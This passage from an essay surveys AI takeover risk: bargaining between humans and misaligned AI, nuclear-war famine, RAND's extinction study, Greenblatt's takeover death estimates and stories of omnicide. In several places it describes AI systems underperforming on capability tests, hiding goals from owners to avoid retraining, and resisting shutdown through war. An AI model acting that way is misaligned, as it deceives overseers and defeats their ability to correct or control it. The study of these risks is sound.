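The same rights could let a misaligned system legally acquire the money and computers it would need for a takeover. Salib and Goldstein accept that conflict might still break out in many ways, and they point out that corporations already have these rights and pursue their own goals. But a court can compel the people who run a corporation to obey it, and it might not be able to compel an AI system with copies in other countries. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, sees corporate rights as a possible legal basis for AI personhood, which would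 break with an American tradition that reserves rights such as free speech for human beings. A legislature that wanted to grant AI systems only contract rights might find it hard to withhold others.

### Capping capabilities

Goldstein also suggests limiting how fast AI improves and restricting the use of AI to develop better AI. These limits would address the commitment problem. In the two-pot example, a cap that kept humans' later chance of winning above 49 percent would remove their reason to attack without requiring them to trust any promise from the AI system. But competing companies and governments would have to accept the cap, and somebody would have to know how capable each system was.

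It may be hard to learn how capable an AI system is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers a rule under which people halt any system they find to be highly capable. This rule gives every capable system a reason to do badly on tests, including a well-aligned one that values continuing its work. In the paper's model, a system hides its ability if it would lose less by hiding than it can expect to gain. Suppose that continuing is worth 100 to the system and that testers catch 40 percent of systems that hide their ability. The expected gain is then 60, so the system will hide its ability if it would lose less than 60 by doing so. People would learn little from a poor test result, and a system caught hiding its ability might still be well aligned.

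The result assumes that highly capable systems are fairly rare and that people really would halt them. Researchers have already gotten language models to deliberately underperform, so the concern is plausible. Mohseni recommends against basing decisions to halt AI on capability alone.

### A peace that leaves people worse off

Mohseni mainly argues that a peaceful bargain can still be a bad one. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for humans this could be less than they had before AI existed. In Fearon's model, if war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake and humans have a 5 percent chance of winning, they should accept as little as 4 percent of it. A bargain on those terms would avoid war, but humans would lose nearly everything they once had.

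Mohseni asks what could keep people at least as well off as before AI if the system doesn't care about them. They need some *leverage*, which can come from the system's dependence on their work or from their ability to damage it. A good enough deal is possible only if

share people need < share of output the AI would lose without them + share they could destroy

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive, so that people need only 10 percent of them to live as well as before. If the AI system could produce 95 percent of its output without human help, people could reduce that output by only 5 percent by refusing to work. A deal that lets them live as well as before is possible only if they could also destroy more than 5 percent of its output. Even then, a system with enough bargaining power can hold out for terms that leave people worse off.

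This seriously challenges hopes based on trade. Comparative advantage may mean that people still add something, but it has to be worth more than the share they need. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Competition among AI systems for human workers would raise people's share only up to the value of their work. People who all offered the same work would also undercut each other, so most of the bargaining power would go to those who controlled something scarce, such as the supply of chips.

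Once people have no leverage over an AI system, what they keep depends on how much it cares about them. If the system always has a use for more resources, the care needed for people to keep their share approaches perfect alignment as the system becomes more capable. If a limited amount of resources would satisfy its goal, it would need to care much less, because it would give up little by leaving people their share.

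Mohseni assumes, and does not prove, that people will lose their leverage. He acknowledges assuming that AI will come to need people less and that people will become less able to hurt it. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could do without people, so an arrangement that is unstable in Mohseni's sense might still serve people well for a long time. Mohseni also concedes that people would lose nothing if the system could achieve its goals without taking anything they had.

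Mohseni's paper conflicts less with Salib and Goldstein's than its title suggests, because they limit their argument to AI systems that can't easily defeat humanity. Trade could keep the peace for a while, and Mohseni wants people to use that time to find ways to hold AI systems to later terms. If people wait until they have lost their leverage, the systems will largely set those terms. The main difficulty is designing a commitment that still holds once one side is clever enough to look for ways around it.

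### Where the model stops applying

Bargaining matters most when neither side can be sure of an easy win. Salib and Goldstein consider today's systems too weak to bargain, because people can switch them off. Goldstein says a vastly stronger AI would have no more reason to negotiate with humans than people who step on an anthill have to negotiate with the ants.

Suppose an AI system has a 99 percent chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1 percent of the pot. Humans can expect about 1 percent of the pot from fighting, and the system would rather fight than give them more than about 2 percent. A deal is still possible, but it is worth very little, and no deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to slightly more than 101 percent.

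The model also assumes that whoever decides to fight bears the losses. Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while others bear the losses. AI companies may be in that position. According to Salib and Goldstein, a company that shuts down a misaligned system keeps the gains, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. The company might therefore provoke a fight that humanity as a whole would have given something up to avoid.

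Finally, two sides can negotiate only if both know they have a dispute. A system that revealed goals different from its owner's would risk immediate retraining, and no law would protect it or enforce any promise it received in return. Under present rules, a system capable of bargaining might therefore do better to hide the dispute.

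## How many people would die, and whether the result could be reversed

When bargaining fails, the fighting may cause only a small share of the deaths. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly 1,000 people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army surrendered soon afterwards. Over the next five years the occupiers murdered about 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands. The Dutch got their country back because foreign armies were still fighting Germany. A conflict involving AI raises the same three questions: how many people die before one side wins, how many die under the winner, and whether the losers can ever regain power.

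### Hunger after a nuclear war

A general war between nuclear powers could kill more people through hunger than through explosions. The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon gives rough estimates in the announcement of CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), a talk at a security research centre at Stanford University. Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as radioactive fallout. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could together ruin farming worldwide and kill up to ten times as many people as the explosions, which approaches the world's population.

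The main environmental danger is *nuclear winter*, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the Earth. Rain soon removes soot from the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years, prolonging the cooling. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, Xia and colleagues estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues predict that less soot would form and spread, with milder effects.

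A National Academies committee of scientists reviewed this research for the US Congress in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than exist now. It proposed that future studies use four cases, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. It did not estimate a death toll itself, partly because the uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to their effects on harvests.

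The amount of soot in the stratosphere depends on how much material burns, how much soot each tonne produces, and what share of the soot rises high enough. Suppose the true value of each could be three times higher or lower than the best guess. If all three errors went the same way, the soot estimate would be wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. This does not include the uncertainty about how farmers and governments would respond.

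*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) explains that studies largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole world. Most of the scientific dispute is about how much soot would get that high. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to predict less. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests have shaped this difference, since severe cooling would make a nuclear first strike disastrous for the country that launched it. He may be right, but that wouldn't establish how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is expected to report on the subject in 2027.

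If a state launched the kind of disarming nuclear strike that AI might make possible, smoke from the fires could cause its own harvests to fail, even if no missile came back. The severity would depend partly on the targets, because a missile silo in open country has much less around it to burn than a city does.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

Vermeer, the RAND researcher who examined ways to fight a rogue AI, also led a 2025 study of human extinction with Lathrop and Moon. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to disprove it. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of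 civilisation as extinction if some people survived.

They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, and found nuclear weapons the least likely of the three to kill everyone. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive, because there aren't enough warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland. This is compatible with Toon's figures, since a war that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave 80 million people alive.

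Extinction by pandemic is harder to rule out. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave about 800,000, and the team thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Leaving only 8,000 would require killing 99.9999 percent. Some communities would also isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to reach them another way. Vermeer's article calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The RAND report, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length, is more cautious. It says the team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely but "cannot rule out the possibility".

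Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, even if AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. The team concluded that making these gases in enormous quantities could leave people nowhere to live, and that this scenario might disprove its hypothesis. It also admitted that AI's role was unclear, since people could do this without it.

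Vermeer says any of these attempts would fail unless the AI system aimed at extinction, controlled the physical systems involved, persuaded or deceived people for long enough, and kept running after the people who maintained it were dead. He thinks someone could plausibly build a system that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to, but that each scenario would be immensely challenging to carry out. He doesn't think the danger justifies giving up the benefits of AI. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the gases and watch for new diseases, which would also help against human attackers.

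Critics object that this is a strange way to imagine a takeover, because a conqueror needs only enough force to make resistance look hopeless, as Germany used in the Netherlands. A system that had already won could kill the survivors later, by any available means, even over centuries.

The RAND study is good evidence about an attack on people who are still free to hide, isolate themselves and fight back, but much weaker evidence about people who have already lost. After a takeover, two of the four requirements would be far easier to meet, because the system would control the machines and would no longer need to deceive anyone. It would still have to manage without human workers, and it would need some reason to kill people who no longer threatened it. The critics don't give such a reason, so they show only that extinction would be possible after a takeover, not that it would be likely.

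### Why a winner might kill people or spare them

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator of the July 2026 attack, has tried to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. He calls Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. He puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years of such a takeover at about 25 percent, and expects about half of the people now alive to die. The half is an average over very different outcomes, ranging from almost no deaths to the death of everyone.

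| Why people would die | Chance that it causes extinction | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| They are in the way of the AI's factories and power plants | 15% | Whether the AI has even a slight motive to spare them |
| The AI wants to kill them, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% | Whether it picked up goals about humans in training |
| Killing them helps the AI to win or to stay in power | 5% | How easily it could win without doing so |

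The three figures add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. (The 5 percent assumes that the factories haven't already killed everyone.) In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. The total is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

In the largest category, the AI has nothing against people. It builds more and more industry, and eventually uses up or overheats the environment that people need. But Greenblatt argues that sparing them would be extremely cheap. It would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and cost less than a billionth of the resources that the AI could eventually reach in space. Even a very weak wish to keep humans alive could therefore be enough. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AI would have some such motive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight one would not suffice:

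0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

He raises this to about 75 percent, because some systems might care a lot about people and others might not want to expand quickly.

A weak motive to keep people alive could fail in several ways. An impatient system might not accept a month's delay to spare them, although impatience would also make it less interested in a takeover. Several AI systems racing each other might all fear that the delay would put them behind. Or a system might never get round to protecting people, just as human organisations are bad at looking after things they care about only slightly. People who survived might not live well either, since an AI that cared very little about them could keep them in a shelter while it destroyed the rest of the living world.

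One reader of the notes puts the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. With 15 percent, the same multiplication gives 0.12, so industrial expansion would kill most people in nearly nine cases out of ten. Most of the disagreement comes from the estimate of whether the AI would care. The reader argues that if training had made a system really care about people, alignment would have worked well enough to prevent the takeover. That seems too strong, because a system with a mixture of goals could care about people slightly and about other things much more. But Greenblatt's 85 percent depends partly on the idea that aliens, or civilisations the AI could never contact, might in effect reward it for keeping humans alive. Nobody can check that, so 85 percent looks too confident.

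How many people die in the takeover itself depends on how strong the AI is. Greenblatt expects a weaker system to kill a larger share of people, because it would have more trouble winning and face more danger afterwards. A much stronger one might win with little bloodshed, and might also keep its human allies alive for a while. The takeover that kills the most people may therefore be one the AI barely wins. Failed attempts could also kill many people, so safety measures that only delayed a takeover might still save lives.

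### Killing almost everyone while aiming at something else

According to Vermeer, none of RAND's three scenarios could happen by accident. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes other routes to omnicide, most of which begin with an aim other than killing everyone. It defines *omnicide* as the killing of all or almost all humans, a lower threshold than RAND's. It sorts such events by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI system. Killing counts as intended if the killers meant to kill some people, even if they never wanted everybody dead.

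In their story without such an intention, robots gradually become the main workers, consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve. The story resembles Critch's earlier one about the production web.

In the story about states, fleets of drones fight a flash war that nobody manages to end. Leaders look weak if they try to stop it, and the drones keep fighting as the people behind them die. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly disease and keeps the vaccine to bargain with, but the bargaining fails.

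The AI system in another story wants to avoid being switched off. It obtains a more general AI, and together they announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. Some people side with them, and a large part of humanity dies in the war that follows. The survivors live pleasantly under the winners for a time. Once the economy can run without people, the AI systems turn the living world, including the people, into building material and fuel, so the final death toll is much higher than the toll at the end of the war.

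Only the story about individuals, in which terrorists rehearse in simulated worlds, starts with people who want to kill everyone. If the other stories could happen, RAND's first requirement is too strict as a general rule, though it may well be right for the three methods RAND studied.

However, these are stories, and they aren't evidence of how likely any of this is. Several also depend on robots that can do nearly every human job. The war between states is the least convincing route to omnicide, because drones that keep fighting need someone to build and charge them, and people far from the front would have a good chance of surviving. The gradual loss of farmland is more troubling, because it would affect everyone and wouldn't require anyone to win a battle.

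### Who could undo the result

Deaths can't be reversed, but survivors can sometimes rebuild a country or remove its rulers. Stix and colleagues' dollar-based scores can't distinguish permanent harm from reversible harm, so it is more useful to ask who would still be willing and able to reverse the outcome.

| Outcome | Who could reverse it | What would stop them |
|---|---|---|
| General war (level 3) | The surviving population, with help from countries that escaped the worst | Famine, cold, and the loss of power, water and trade |
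| AI-backed dictatorship in one state (level 4) | Rivals within the regime, citizens, foreign governments | Loyal machines, surveillance, nuclear weapons |
| One human ruler over all states (level 5) | Rivals within the regime, or a successor with other ideas | No foreign power is left to help |
| AI takeover (level 5) | People whose work the AI still needs, or another AI system | The AI may come to need nobody |

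After a general war, conditions could prevent a recovery even if nobody was trying to. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far from any explosion, and overwhelm governments just when people need them most. The National Academies' committee adds that temperature changes could last for decades after the smoke cleared, because the oceans respond slowly. Recovery could still be possible, even if it took generations.

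AI could block some of the ways dictatorships end. In Portugal in 1974, army officers overthrew the government, and troops sent against them refused to fire. In Spain, the dictator Franco died in 1975, and the country adopted a democratic constitution three years later. Robots that obeyed a dictator would fire when ordered. Machines instructed to preserve his regime could also keep doing so after his death, although his heirs might fight over who commanded them.

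Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dictatorship has a 5 percent chance of falling in any year. Its chance of lasting a century is then

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or less than 1 percent. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, the regime would have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. Even then its rule wouldn't be permanent in the strict sense. To the people living under it, the difference would hardly matter.

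Level 5 is harder to reverse than level 4, even if the two rulers are equally brutal and use the same machines. The main reason is that a dictator who ruled only one state would still have foreign enemies, who could develop better AI, shelter his opponents or invade, while a ruler of every state would have none.

An AI system that took over would also lack the weaknesses of a human ruler. It need not die, and it could copy itself. While it still needed human workers, people could go on strike or sabotage its power supply. Once it no longer needed them, they would have to hope that it made a mistake, that another AI system took their side, or that it chose to give power back. Greenblatt stresses that people would remain powerless even if the AI killed nobody. For this reason, the Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists human disempowerment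 as a catastrophe separate from extinction.

### What the probabilities refer to

People who work on AI often state a *p(doom)*, their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some mean extinction, while others also count the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The figures below are therefore not all estimates of the same outcome.

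| Who | Figure | Probability of what |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "Doom" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | "Doom" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Forecasters, according to Vermeer | often 0–10% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | about 25% | Extinction within 300 years, if AI has already taken over |

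Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, gives no number but says doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says anybody who offers such an estimate, presumably including himself, is "just making a wild guess".

One person could honestly give several of these answers without changing her mind. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI takeover at 20 percent and accepts Greenblatt's figures for what would follow. Her p(doom) is 20 percent if doom means losing control, but 5 percent (0.2 × 0.25) if it means extinction through a takeover. Her own chance of dying in or after a takeover, if she is typical, is 10 percent (0.2 × 0.5).

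Two estimates of about 50 percent can measure different things. A commenter on the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50 percent than to 99. Greenblatt's 50 percent is the share of people he expects to die. If a takeover had equal chances of killing everyone and killing nobody, both estimates would be right. If it were certain to kill a quarter of humanity, about 2 billion people, the commenter's figure should be 100 percent and Greenblatt's 25.

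The date and conditions attached to an estimate also affect what it means. A 10 percent chance by 2100 is much less urgent than a 10 percent chance within a decade. An estimate that assumes people carry on as they are should be higher than one that assumes they will respond to warnings. Surveys solve part of this problem by asking everyone the same question, and Vermeer notes that AI researchers in such surveys do regard extinction as plausible. But two researchers who both answer 5 percent may still have different AI systems and different decades in mind.

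Greenblatt doubts that people should act very differently if a takeover would kill 25 percent of people rather than 90 percent. He is surely right when the decision is whether to prevent a takeover. But the difference could matter a good deal to people already losing a war against an AI system, because they would have less reason to fight to the end if they expected to survive a surrender.
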